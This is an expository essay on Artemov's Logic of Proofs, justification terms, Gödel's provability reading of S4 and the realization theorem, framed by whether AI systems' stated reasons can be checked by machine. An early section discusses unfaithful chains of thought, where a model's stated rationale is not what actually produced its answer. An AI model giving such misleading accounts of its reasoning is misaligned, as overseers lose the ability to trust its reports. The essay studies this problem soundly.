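# Can Artemov's Logic of Proofs make an AI system's stated reasons checkable?

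## What would it mean to check an AI system's stated reasons?

The Logic of Proofs (LP) is a formal logic that Sergei Artemov introduced in 1995 to solve a problem in the foundations of mathematics. Older logics can express that a statement has a proof, and LP can also specify the proof. In LP, the formula t:F means "t is a proof of F", where t is an expression that a computer program can take apart and inspect. Logicians then extended the idea to knowledge and belief, which led to a wider family of systems called justification logics, where t can be any kind of reason for F.

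AI systems now give reasons as well, in ordinary prose, but there is little agreement on how to judge whether those reasons are good. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) surveyed the methods in use and found that researchers apply many different criteria, often using the same name for different ones.

### Reasons as generated text

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. When asked whether a bill was late, it will usually give an answer with reasons. The free text that gives the reasons is called a rationale. It may come after the answer, when the user asks "why?", or before it, in which case researchers call it a chain of thought. Developers encourage chains of thought because models solve more hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, and they train many models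 to produce a chain of thought for any question.

Either way, the rationale is output, made by the same process as the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe that process as one function M, applied again and again. It takes the whole text so far, S_k, and returns one more token, which joins the end of the text:

S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

Only the text carries information from one pass to the next. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word to the board each time. The person would write down results, perhaps in a private shorthand, and leave out most of the work behind them. They would need the board to reach the solution, but a visitor who read it could still misunderstand how they got there.

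They make the same point with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from all those before it. It needs every earlier entry to compute 42, but the list does not show the formula. A program that computed two numbers per pass and printed only the second would also reach 42, with half the list missing. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on what happens inside models during multi-step reasoning, supports this point. It reports that models use the written steps as external memory but also run several lines of computation in parallel. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer without being a record of the computation.

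How much this matters depends on what the person asking wants. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask a model "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would, if true, make sense of the answer, and seldom want a trace of the model's activations. That seems right for an accountant with one bill to settle, who can use a sound argument wherever it comes from. Someone deciding whether to let the same model sort the next ten thousand bills also needs to know what its answers depend on.

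### Four checks on one sentence

Suppose a model reads a file of business documents, answers that an invoice was overdue, and gives this reason: "The invoice was issued on 3 March and payment is due within 30 days, so on 10 April it was overdue."

The step check tests whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises by accepted rules. Thirty days from 3 March is 2 April, so the rationale would fail this check if it had used 1 April instead of 10 April.

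The premise check tests whether evidence supports the premises, which means looking at the invoice and the contract. If the invoice is dated 13 March, payment was not due until 12 April, and the conclusion is wrong even though the reasoning is valid.

Before a machine can do the step check, a person or another program has to rewrite the sentence in a formal language. The translation check tests whether the formal version means the same as the text. It fails if "30 days" in the text means working days but the formal version counts calendar days. Thirty working days from 3 March end in mid-April, so the bill was not yet late on the 10th.

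The faithfulness check tests whether the stated reason is what led the model to its answer. If the scanned invoice carried a stamp reading "OVERDUE" and the model would have given the same answer whatever the dates, a rationale based on the dates fails this check, even when it is true and the conclusion follows from it.

That last check concerns the model, whereas the step, premise and translation checks concern the invoice and the text about it. Checking the dates will not reveal the stamp's influence, so one has to experiment on the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple test, which is to change an intermediate step that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from validity, its word for the soundness of the steps, and points out that a rationale can reflect exactly what the model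 relied on and still be incorrect. Reading the text is a poor substitute for the experiment, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) found that reading only partly reveals which steps mattered to the answer.

The research literature divides these checks a little differently. Lee and Hockenmaier use "groundedness" for agreement with the information in the user's query, including any documents that come with it, and "validity" for freedom from errors of inference. In their example, a step that puts Albert Einstein's death in 1965 is ungrounded if the query gives the year as 1955, and invalid if the earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. Groundedness is narrower than the premise check, because a premise can match a document that is mistaken. Lee and Hockenmaier found that most authors use "faithfulness" for consistency with the query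 and the earlier steps, while others use it for an accurate picture of the model's internal process. The faithfulness check uses the second sense.

Checking an AI system's answer is not enough to check its reasons, because a correct answer can follow an invalid argument. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark, ProcessBench, on which up to 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems had invalid reasoning behind them. In many cases, including the invoice example, the person asking also has no answer key and wants the reasons in order to check the answer.

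### What a machine can check in a derivation

The step check is the one that logicians know how to automate, provided the argument is written as a formal derivation. A derivation starts from axioms, which are formulas accepted without argument. *Intuitionistic Logic versus Classical Logic* (Makarenko, 2019) lists ten axiom patterns for classical propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then". The first is F → (G → F), which means that if F is true, then F is true whatever else is true. The only rule, modus ponens, permits the step from F and F → G to G. A derivation is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying modus ponens to two earlier lines.

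For the invoice, let A stand for "the invoice bears the issue date 3 March", B for "payment is due within 30 days", U for "nobody had paid by 10 April" and O for "the invoice was overdue on 10 April". One derivation is:

1. A (premise)
2. B (premise)
3. U (premise)
4. A → (B → (U → O)) (premise)
5. B → (U → O) (modus ponens, lines 1 and 4)
6. U → O (modus ponens, lines 2 and 5)
7. O (modus ponens, lines 3 and 6)

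Premise U is missing from the rationale. A human reader supplies it without noticing, but the derivation cannot be completed unless someone writes it down. Line 4 contains the calendar arithmetic and the meaning of "overdue", and a more thorough version would derive that line from general rules about dates.

To check line 7, a program looks for an earlier line of the form X → O and another that consists of X alone. Lines 6 and 3 match, so line 7 passes. The program compares strings of symbols without using their meanings, so replacing the four letters with four nonsense words wouldn't change the result. Passing this check therefore doesn't show that A is true or that O accurately represents what the model wrote.

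### The box, and what Gödel left open

None of the formulas in the invoice derivation above mentions proof. Logicians who want to reason about provability itself use modal logic, which adds to the ordinary symbols a box, □, that can go in front of any formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives "it is necessary that" as the basic reading and describes similar operators for obligation, time, belief and knowledge. Which axioms are reasonable depends on the reading. For example, □F → F is a good axiom for necessity, because whatever is necessary is true, but a bad one for obligation, because people do not always do what they ought to.

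S4 is the modal logic that matters for LP. It has everything in classical propositional logic and three further patterns of axiom:

- □(F → G) → (□F → □G). If an implication has the box and its "if" part has the box, then its "then" part has it too.
- □F → F. Whatever has the box is true.
- □F → □□F. Whatever has the box has it as a boxed formula, so a second box adds nothing new.

Besides modus ponens, S4 has a rule called necessitation: if F is a theorem, so is □F. A theorem is a formula derivable from the axioms without premises. The rule does not turn the premise A about the invoice into □A, and it should not, because logic cannot establish the date on an invoice.

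In 1933 Kurt Gödel published a two-page paper in which he read the box as "provable". He wanted to explain the logic of intuitionism to mathematicians who reason classically. Intuitionism is L. E. J. Brouwer's philosophy of mathematics, in which a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it, and its logic is weaker than classical logic. Gödel's translation in essence puts a box in front of every part of an intuitionist's formula, and the result can then be tested for whether it is a theorem of S4. For example, intuitionists reject the law of excluded middle, "F or not F", as a general law. Its translation, □F ∨ □¬□F, means that either F is provable or it is provable that F is not provable, and this is not a theorem of S4. Gödel stated that his translation turns every intuitionistic theorem into a theorem of S4 and conjectured the converse, which J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred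 Tarski proved in 1948.

Under Gödel's reading, the axioms of S4 become plausible claims about proofs. The first two are that if F → G and F are provable, so is G, and that whatever is provable is true. Fitting (2018), in *What Are Justification Logics?*, reads the third as the claim that any proof of F can be checked, and that the check is itself a proof that F is provable.

Gödel saw that "provable" cannot be made exact in the obvious way, by letting □F mean that F has a derivation in a particular formal system. Suppose the system is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and F is a contradiction, ⊥. The axiom □⊥ → ⊥ then means that arithmetic is consistent, that is, that it does not prove a contradiction. Necessitation puts a box in front of this axiom, so arithmetic would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for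 any consistent system of this strength. He concluded that the box had to mean provable by any correct means. This reading keeps the axioms but gives no exact account of what the box refers to.

Artemov (1998), in *Explicit Provability*, traces the trouble to the word "provable". In arithmetic, numbers serve as codes for formulas and proofs, and "F is provable" becomes "there is a number x such that x codes a proof of F". This asserts that a proof exists without producing one. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in unusual structures that contain extra elements beyond the ordinary numbers. In such a structure, x may be one of the extra elements, with no corresponding proof that anyone could write down. So arithmetic cannot in general derive F from "F is provable". When the formula names a particular proof t, however, we can decode t and check it line by line.

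In the invoice example, if a system provides only □O, read as "there is a proof that the invoice was overdue", a checking program has no proof to check. If the system provides the seven lines above, the program can check them.

Gödel returned to the problem in a lecture in Vienna in 1938 and suggested building the logic on statements of the form "t is a proof of F". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic*, the lecture stayed unpublished until 1995, by which time Artemov had arrived at the idea independently and developed it into LP. The question is whether a logic that replaces S4's box with explicit proofs can make an AI system's stated reasons checkable by machine. Because those reasons come as prose and not as derivations, we also need to ask which of the four checks such a logic could be used for, and how much work they would take.

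## How does the Logic of Proofs write a reason into a formula?

LP adds formulas of the form t:F to classical propositional logic. These can appear anywhere other formulas can, including after a "not", on either side of an arrow, or inside another formula of the same kind, as in s:(t:F).

### Terms and axioms

The simplest terms are variables x, y, z, which stand for arbitrary proofs, and constants a, b, c, which stand for proofs of axioms. Three operations build longer terms: application (t·s), sum (t+s) and the checking operation (!t). Kuznets and Studer, in *Weak Arithmetical Interpretations for the Logic of Proofs*, give the whole grammar in two lines, in which the bar means "or" and p is any atomic proposition:

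t ::= c | x | (t·t) | (t+t) | !t

F ::= p | ⊥ | (F → F) | t:F

"Not", "and" and "or" are abbreviations, as usual in classical logic. The colon binds more tightly than the arrow, so t:F → G means (t:F) → G.

The axioms are those of classical propositional logic and four more patterns:

- Application: t:(F → G) → (s:F → (t·s):G)
- Sum: s:F → (s+t):F and t:F → (s+t):F
- Factivity: t:F → F
- Checking: t:F → !t:(t:F)

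LP has two rules. One is modus ponens, and the other lets us write c:A when A is an axiom and c is a constant.

We can treat a proof as a list of lines, like the invoice derivation. If t contains the line F → G and s contains the line F, we can put the two lists end to end and add G by modus ponens. The term t·s stands for the result. The sum s+t is the two lists joined with nothing added, so it proves whatever either of them proves. The checking operation takes a proof t of F and returns a second proof, which shows that t proves F. Factivity, the principle that whatever has a proof is true, involves no operation.

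If we replace every term with a box, the axioms for application, factivity and checking become the three modal axioms of S4. The sum axiom becomes □F → □F, which is trivial because S4 has no way to distinguish one proof from another.

If s proves F and t proves G, then the sum s+t proves both, which makes sense only if one proof can have several conclusions. Artemov therefore counts every line of a derivation, not only the last, as something the derivation proves. He calls the difference mostly cosmetic for ordinary proof systems, since either convention can be converted into the other, but the choice changes the logic. Vladimir Krupski axiomatized the version in which each proof has exactly one conclusion, and one of its theorems is ¬(x:A ∧ x:(A → A)). If we replaced the proof terms with □, this would mean that A and A → A are never both provable, which is false in every normal modal logic,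 including S4.

*Proof Realization of Intuitionistic and Modal Logics* (Artemov, 1996) reports a theorem that these three operations are enough for LP terms to express any operation on proofs that we can specify in propositional language, provided the operation starts from positive information, such as "x is a proof of P". The theorem does not cover operations that start from "x is not a proof of P".

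### Constants and what they stand for

The rule for constants uses a constant specification, a list of pairs (c, A) that matches constants with axioms. The rule permits c:A only if the pair (c, A) is on the list. Logicians call a list axiomatically appropriate if every axiom has at least one constant. A list may pair each constant with a single axiom, or pair one constant with every instance of a pattern. With an empty list, no formula of the form t:F is a theorem.

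A short derivation shows a constant at work. It builds a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B:

1. A → (B → (A ∧ B)) (axiom of classical logic)
2. c:(A → (B → (A ∧ B))) (rule for constants)
3. x:A → (c·x):(B → (A ∧ B)) (application axiom and line 2)
4. x:A → (y:B → ((c·x)·y):(A ∧ B)) (application axiom and line 3)
5. x:A ∧ y:B → ((c·x)·y):(A ∧ B) (propositional logic, from line 4)

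Here c stands for a proof of line 1. Since line 1 is an axiom, that proof is one line long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some More Technical Matters* gives the same derivation and adds that the full reading of line 5 includes the condition "given c:(A → (B → (A ∧ B)))". If the list assigned c only to some other axiom, line 2 would not be allowed and line 5 would not follow.

The matching result for "or" needs a sum. If a is a proof of A → (A ∨ B) and b is a proof of B → (A ∨ B), then LP proves x:A ∨ y:B → (a·x + b·y):(A ∨ B). We know that x proves A or that y proves B, but not which, so the term has to work in both cases. Artemov showed that no term without a sum works when x and y are different variables.

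LP's grammar and its rule for constants even allow a constant to occur inside the axiom that it justifies. The encyclopedia's example comes from G. E. Moore's paradox, in which someone predicts rain and adds that they don't believe their own prediction. With R for "it will rain", LP proves that no x justifies R ∧ ¬(c·x):R. The proof uses a constant c to justify the axiom (R ∧ ¬(c·x):R) → R, which contains c.

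Facts about the world never appear in the constant specification, because it contains only axioms. They enter as premise terms. In the invoice example, let x, y and u be reasons for the issue date (A), the payment period (B) and the absence of payment (U), and let r be a reason for the rule that connects them to the conclusion (O). LP then proves:

r:(A → (B → (U → O))) → (x:A → (y:B → (u:U → (((r·x)·y)·u):O)))

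The proof uses the application axiom three times, once for each modus ponens in the original derivation, and no constants. The final term shows that the conclusion rests on r, x, y and u. If the writer forgot the premise about payment, the term would stop at (r·x)·y, which justifies only U → O. LP shows how the conclusion depends on x, the reason for A, but x is only a letter, so someone still has to look at the invoice to check the premise. A scanned invoice is also evidence rather than proof, and other justification logics drop factivity to allow for that.

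A term for one formula need not be a term for an equivalent formula. In S4, □P → □(P ∧ P) is a theorem, so whoever knows P also knows "P and P". LP does not prove x:P → x:(P ∧ P). From x:P, the derivation above gives ((c·x)·x):(P ∧ P), where the longer term includes the extra step. The encyclopedia extends the example to a conjunction with as many copies of P as the universe has elementary particles. In ordinary modal logic, whoever knows P also knows that conjunction, whereas in LP someone has to build a term for it.

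### Every theorem has a term

LP can turn its own proofs into terms. If F is a theorem, there is a variable-free term p such that p:F is also a theorem. This property is called internalization, and you can find p by following the proof of F line by line. The table does this for A → A, with d, e and h as constants for the three axioms in the proof.

| Line | Formula | Source | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
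| 1 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | axiom | d |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | axiom | e |
| 3 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 | d·e |
| 4 | A → (A → A) | axiom | h |
| 5 | A → A | modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 | (d·e)·h |

The general recipe assigns a term to each line of a proof. An axiom gets a constant. A line that follows by modus ponens from G → F and G gets u·v, where u and v are the terms for those two lines. A line of the form c:A, which comes from the rule for constants, gets !c, by the checking axiom. The recipe works only if the constant specification covers every axiom that the proof uses. Artemov describes the finished term as a blueprint of the derivation.

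The same method works with premises. If B follows from A₁, ..., Aₙ, then there is a term t(x₁, ..., xₙ) that justifies B whenever each xᵢ justifies Aᵢ. The invoice term above is an example.

S4's rule of necessitation goes from a proved formula F to □F, which doesn't record how F was proved. LP replaces this rule with internalization, which produces a term p such that p:F is provable. The term p records which axioms the proof of F used and how modus ponens combined them.

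### What a term means in arithmetic

So far, terms are only symbols that obey certain axioms. To show that the axioms describe real proofs, Artemov translated LP into Peano arithmetic. A translation, written with a star, assigns a sentence of arithmetic to each atomic proposition and a number to each variable and constant. It turns t:F into Prf(t\*, F\*), which means that the number t\* codes a proof of F\*.

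Prf can be any formula that meets a few conditions. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a given number codes a proof of a given sentence. The sentences that have proofs must be exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic. Each proof must have finitely many conclusions, and for any two proofs there must be a proof of everything that either one proves. These conditions guarantee that application, sum and checking can be interpreted as computable functions on numbers. The familiar predicate "x codes a derivation that contains the sentence y" meets all the conditions, and for that predicate the sum of two proofs is their concatenation.

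Artemov's completeness theorem shows that LP, with a given constant specification, proves F if and only if Peano arithmetic proves F\* under every translation that makes the formulas in that specification true. LP therefore contains no false law about proofs and omits no law about particular proofs that its language can express.

For the second direction, Artemov takes a formula F that LP does not prove and builds a translation in which F\* is false. An exhaustive search for a derivation of F fails and yields a set of formulas that can all be true together while F is false. He then defines an unusual version of Prf, using the kind of self-reference Gödel used to prove incompleteness. It accepts ordinary derivations as proofs, and also the codes of LP terms, where the code of t counts as a proof of X exactly when t:X is in the set. Everything it counts as proved is still a theorem of arithmetic.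 The proof relies on this unusual version, so completeness is a claim about all acceptable versions of Prf together, not about the familiar one alone.

Artemov's theorem requires a finite constant specification. Any proof uses finitely many axioms, so a finite list is always enough for it, but different theorems may need different lists. Kuznets and Studer removed the restriction for a wide class of infinite lists. They call their translation "weak" because it is not known whether computable functions can still perform the three operations.

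### Trusting one proof and trusting all proofs

The factivity axiom caused trouble for Gödel's box, but under Artemov's translation Peano arithmetic proves every instance of it. Each instance has the form "if n codes a proof of F, then F", for a particular number n and sentence F. If n codes a proof of F, then arithmetic proves F, and so it also proves the implication. If n does not code a proof of F, arithmetic can prove that by calculation, and the implication follows because its "if" part is false. In either case, a program can find the proof of the implication by running the proof checker on n.

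This argument needs a particular n, so it does not give the general principle "if F has a proof, then F". Martin Löb's theorem shows that arithmetic can prove this principle for a sentence F if and only if it already proves F.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose arithmetic proves "if F has a proof, then F". Adding ¬F as an axiom gives a larger system, which proves that F has no proof in arithmetic. This is equivalent to the larger system being consistent, so the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means that arithmetic already proves F.

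Each reading of "provable" therefore has its own logic. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that the laws of "some proof exists" are those of the modal logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. GL has the axiom □(□F → F) → □F in place of □F → F. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of Solovay's theorem. Artemov's *On Two Models of Provability* (2007) treats GL and LP as complementary, since LP represents proofs as objects, which GL does not, but only GL can express Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

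The difference matters in practice for theorem provers, the programs that build and check formal proofs. Their users often want to add a new inference rule to avoid repeating a long derivation. In *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, Artemov (1999) asks what one must assume to do this safely. He starts from the principle that we cannot trust a verified fact more than we trust the system that verified it. Any further assumption made in adding the rule is therefore one more thing we have to trust.

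The usual way to verify a new rule is to prove inside the system that if the rule's premises are provable, so is its conclusion. But this does not ensure that the rule adds no new theorems. Artemov shows that rules verified this way are always safe exactly when the system satisfies reflection, which means that whenever it proves "F is provable", it also proves F. Some consistent systems fail this condition. For example, Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" proves that it can derive a contradiction, but it is consistent and so cannot derive one. By Löb's theorem, even a consistent system that satisfies reflection cannot prove that it does. A stronger system can prove this about the first but not about itself, which leads to a tower of ever stronger systems. Artemov shows that the natural theory for verifying the whole tower is so strong that no program could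 list its theorems.

Artemov's alternative, explicit reflection, requires more at the start, because whoever proposes a rule must supply a computable function f and prove, inside the system, that whenever y is a proof of the premises, f(y) is a proof of the conclusion. The function then gives a way to rewrite any proof that uses the new rule as one that does not. The system can verify that the rewriting works, so no stronger system is necessary. Artemov recommended the method to designers of provers and wrote that the group behind Nuprl, a prover developed at Cornell University, was exploring how to build it in.

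Explicit reflection is useful but limited for an automated system that has to rely on its own checker. When a particular proof passes, the system can infer the conclusion without assuming that its checker is always right, because it can reproduce the proof itself. But it cannot establish in advance that everything it will ever prove is true. Explicit reflection also doesn't provide the basic trust in the system. Artemov shows that a system's theorems of the form "t is a proof of F" are all correct if and only if the system is consistent, and the system cannot prove its own consistency.

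Researchers later looked for partial ways around this limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes a result by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar for the theorem prover HOL. They built a model of HOL inside HOL and showed that if the inner version proves a statement of a certain kind, the statement is true in the outer one. They used the result to implement one approach to machine self-verification.

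### LP terms and the proof terms of Lean

Like LP, proof assistants such as Lean write proofs as terms. They rest on the Curry-Howard correspondence, which treats a formula as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type. A proof of F → G is a function that turns any proof of F into a proof of G. Logicians write such functions in the lambda calculus, where λx.t is the function that takes x and returns t. To check a proof, the proof assistant's kernel computes the term's type and compares it with the statement being proved.

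*Library Cpdt.Reflection* shows such a term for the theorem (True ∧ True) → (True ∨ (True ∧ (True → True))), as the proof assistant Coq prints it. The term begins with "fun H", which introduces a function whose input H is a proof of True ∧ True. The rest of the term uses H to construct a proof of the right-hand side.

LP terms closely resemble λ-terms, and application works the same way in both systems. LP has no symbol for λ and uses constants instead, as in combinatory logic, which builds functions from a few basic ones. Artemov shows how to define λ within LP for a restricted class of derivations. The checking operation, !, makes the restriction necessary. If x is a proof of A, then !x is a proof of x:A, but we cannot turn this into a proof of A → x:A, because A can be true without x being a proof of it.

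The larger difference is that LP treats the claim "t is a proof of F" as an ordinary formula, t:F. We can therefore negate it (¬t:F), state that s proves it (s:(t:F)), or write a theorem about what follows if x proves A. In Lean, "t has type F" is a result from the checking program rather than a formula, so we can't negate it or use it as a premise inside a theorem. Artemov observes in his 2007 survey that Curry-Howard covers only the simple case of internalization, in which the premises and the conclusion contain no proof terms.

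An LP term can prove many formulas, so a reader needs to know which one it is supposed to justify. A term in Lean, by contrast, has only one type, although that type can be written in different ways.

Writing the reason into the formula is useful when an argument is itself about proofs, for example when one system reasons from the fact that another has checked something. It gives LP no advantage over Lean for checking a finished proof, because Lean needs only the term and its type.

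### Adding "for all" and "there is"

LP is propositional, so it treats "the invoice was overdue" as a single unit. The rule behind the invoice example applies to every invoice and every date: if the payment period has passed and nobody has paid, the invoice is overdue. Writing that rule requires variables for objects and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", which LP lacks.

The formula t:F is ambiguous when F contains a variable for objects. Let Φ(x) mean that invoice x is overdue. "t is a proof of Φ(x)" could mean that t proves the formula with x left open, and so works for any invoice, or that t proves it for one particular value of x. *On Semantics of First-Order Justification Logic with Binding Modalities* (Yavorskaya and Popova, 2025) distinguishes these readings with a subscript that lists the variables whose values are fixed. The first is written t:_∅ Φ(x) and the second t:_{x}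 Φ(x). An operation called gen_x turns a proof of Φ(x) into a proof of "for all x, Φ(x)", but only when x is not in the subscript, so it cannot turn a proof about one invoice into a proof about all of them.

Propositional LP is decidable and has a complete set of axioms, but Artemov and Yavorskaya (2001), in *On first order logic of proofs*, showed that the first-order version is not recursively axiomatizable. This means no program can generate exactly the laws that hold under the arithmetical reading. The logic is also not recursively axiomatizable if it quantifies over proofs, as in "there is a proof x such that x:F". *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) attributes that result to Rostislav Yavorsky.

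Artemov and Yavorskaya later found a system, FOLP, that covers much of what people wanted from a first-order version. *First order logic of proofs* (Yavorskaya 2012) describes it. They interpreted FOLP in Peano arithmetic, and it can supply terms for the boxes in first-order S4. Because of the 2001 result, FOLP cannot contain every arithmetical law about proofs. Logicians have proved completeness for first-order systems only with other kinds of model. Yavorskaya and Popova prove it for a version with both terms and boxes, using models made of possible worlds in which each term counts as evidence for certain formulas. The negative results concern lists of all the laws, and a program can still check any particular first-order derivation line by line.

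## What does the realization theorem prove, and what does it need as input?

If we replace every term in an LP formula with a box, we get a modal formula. Logicians call this formula the forgetful projection, because it keeps the claim that there is a reason but discards the reason itself. Artemov's realization theorem shows that we can reverse this step for any theorem of S4, replacing its boxes with terms so that the result is a theorem of LP.

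### The theorem in both directions

Write F° for the forgetful projection of an LP formula F. The full result, as stated by Kuznets, in *A Note on the Use of Sum in the Logic of Proofs*, is an equivalence with two halves:

- If LP proves F, then S4 proves F°.
- If S4 proves G, then LP proves some formula F such that F° = G.

Logicians call such an F a realization of G.

Going from LP to S4 is easy. An LP proof becomes an S4 proof once we replace its terms with boxes and fill in short proofs of the projected axioms, which are all theorems of S4. Modus ponens works the same way in both logics. Where LP's rule for constants gives c:A for an axiom A, S4 gets the projection, □A, by necessitation.

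Going from S4 to LP is harder because a box doesn't indicate which term should replace it, and most choices fail. For example, □A → □(A ∨ B) is a theorem of S4. Replacing both boxes with x gives x:A → x:(A ∨ B), which is not a theorem of LP. But if a is a constant for the axiom A → (A ∨ B), then x:A → (a·x):(A ∨ B) is a theorem.

Together, the two halves mean that the theorems of S4 are exactly the projections of the theorems of LP. *Explicit Provability and Constructive Semantics* (Artemov 2001) calls Gödel's provability calculus "nothing but the forgetful projection of LP". Since LP also has an exact reading in arithmetic, each S4 theorem about what is provable abbreviates a law about particular proofs, which gives Gödel's box the meaning he was looking for.

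### Boxes that take reasons and boxes that give them

If we read □A as "there is a proof of A", then □A → □B means that if A has a proof, so does B. We can support that claim with a method that turns any proof x of A into a proof t(x) of B. We write this in LP as x:A → t(x):B. The logician Thoralf Skolem had used the same device for quantifiers, replacing "there is a y" with a function that computes y from whatever it depends on.

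In longer formulas, whether a box calls for a variable or a computed term depends on its polarity. The formula as a whole is positive. In G → H, H has the same polarity as the whole implication and G has the opposite polarity. "Not" reverses polarity, while "and", "or" and the box leave it unchanged. In □A → □B, the box before A is negative and the box before B is positive. In (□A → B) → C, the box is positive because it is to the left of both arrows, so its polarity is reversed twice.

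In a normal realization, each negative box becomes its own variable, and each positive box becomes a term that may contain those variables. Fitting's *Quasi-Realization* describes the variables as inputs and the positive terms as outputs. The only box in ¬□A is negative, so the formula becomes ¬x:A. Because x stands for an arbitrary proof, this means that A has no proof.

The stronger form of the realization theorem is that every theorem of S4 has a normal realization provable in LP, with a constant specification in which each constant justifies at most one axiom.

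### From a modal proof to terms

Artemov's proof of the theorem is an algorithm. Its input is a proof of the modal formula in a sequent calculus, a proof system whose lines have the form Γ ⇒ Δ, where Γ and Δ are lists of formulas. Such a line, called a sequent, means that if everything in Γ is true, then at least one formula in Δ is true. Boxes in Δ keep the polarity that they have in their own formulas, and boxes in Γ have the opposite polarity. Besides the rules for "and", "or", "not" and the arrow, the calculus for S4 has two rules for the box:

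- Left box rule: from A, □A, Γ ⇒ Δ, infer □A, Γ ⇒ Δ.
- Right box rule: from □Γ ⇒ A, infer □Γ, Π ⇒ Σ, □A.

In the right box rule, □Γ is a list in which every formula begins with a box, and Π and Σ are any extra formulas.

The proof must also be cut-free. The cut rule lets us prove a formula C in one place, use it as a premise in another, and then drop it. Formally, it lets us infer Γ ⇒ Δ from the two sequents Γ ⇒ Δ, C and C, Γ ⇒ Δ. A box in C then has one polarity where we prove C and the opposite polarity where we use it, so it would have to be both a variable and a computed term. Without cut, every formula in the proof is part of the formula we are proving, and each box keeps its polarity. Every S4 theorem has a cut-free proof, though it can be much longer than a proof with cuts.

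Novak (2009), in *Computer-Aided Reasoning about Knowledge and Justifications*, gives the algorithm in enough detail to program. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Follow each box from line to line through the proof. All the copies of one box form a family, and every box in a family will get the same term.
2. Give each negative family its own variable. For a positive family, find the places where the right box rule introduces one of its boxes. If there are n of them, give the family the sum u₁ + ... + uₙ, where each u is a placeholder for a term to be computed later. If there are none, the proof never relies on the box, and a variable will do.
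3. Work from the start of the proof to its last line, turning each sequent into an implication that LP can prove. The rules for the ordinary connectives need only classical logic. The left box rule needs factivity, x:A → A.
4. At each use of the right box rule, compute a term. The line above the rule has already become a theorem of the form x₁:G₁ ∧ ... ∧ xₖ:Gₖ → F. Internalization turns the proof of that theorem into a term s for F, made from constants and from !x₁, ..., !xₖ. Replace the placeholder for this use of the rule with s everywhere. The sum axiom then extends s:F to the family's whole sum.

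When the algorithm reaches the last line, no placeholders are left, and the result is a realization together with its LP proof.

### A worked example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy realizes the S4 theorem □A ∨ □B → □(□A ∨ B). It starts from an axiomatic proof, which is easier to read than a sequent proof, and places the S4 derivation beside its counterpart in the Logic of Proofs. The constant a justifies x:A → (x:A ∨ B), and the constant b justifies B → (x:A ∨ B).

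| Line | S4 | LP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → (□A ∨ B) | x:A → (x:A ∨ B) |
| 2 | □(□A → (□A ∨ B)) | a:(x:A → (x:A ∨ B)) |
| 3 | □□A → □(□A ∨ B) | !x:(x:A) → (a·!x):(x:A ∨ B) |
| 4 | □A → □□A | x:A → !x:(x:A) |
| 5 | □A → □(□A ∨ B) | x:A → (a·!x):(x:A ∨ B) |
| 6 | B → (□A ∨ B) | B → (x:A ∨ B) |
| 7 | □(B → (□A ∨ B)) | b:(B → (x:A ∨ B)) |
| 8 | □B → □(□A ∨ B) | y:B → (b·y):(x:A ∨ B) |
| 9 | □A ∨ □B → □(□A ∨ B) | x:A ∨ y:B → (a·!x + b·y):(x:A ∨ B) |

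In S4, line 9 follows directly from lines 5 and 8 because both end in the same formula. In LP they end in different formulas, since a·!x and b·y are different terms. The sum axiom lets us replace each term with a·!x + b·y, so the formulas match and we can combine the two cases.

The final term shows the steps of the argument. If we have a proof x of A, we check it, which gives !x, and apply a to the result. If we have a proof y of B, we apply b to it directly. The inner □A on the right is also positive, and its term here is x. The algorithm would produce a longer term for that box, d·!x, where d is a constant for the axiom x:A → A, because it would treat A as a conclusion drawn from x:A by factivity.

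We need the sum because we use two separate variables. Kuznets proved that S4 has realizations without any sums, provided that A → (A ∨ B) and B → (A ∨ B) are both axioms and every negative box gets the same variable. For the simpler theorem □A ∨ □B → □(A ∨ B), we can let one constant c justify both axioms, and then x:A ∨ x:B → (c·x):(A ∨ B) is a theorem. This removes the sum, but the formula no longer distinguishes the reason for A from the reason for B, and anyone who wants to check the premises will need that distinction.

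### Where the premises' reasons come from

Let D stand for "the due date passed without payment" and, as before, O for "the invoice was overdue on 10 April". S4 proves that if D and D → O both have the box, so does O:

□D ∧ □(D → O) → □O

Both boxes on the left are negative, so they become variables. The box on the right is positive, and the application axiom supplies its term:

x:D ∧ y:(D → O) → (y·x):O

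This combines any reason x for D with any reason y for the rule into the reason y·x for O. Realization therefore helps with the step check but, like the longer invoice term, does not do the premise check.

Asking for a realization of □D alone does not avoid this. The realization theorem applies only to theorems of S4, and □D is not one, because D is a fact about the world. LP also cannot prove t:D for any term t, because factivity would then make D a theorem of LP.

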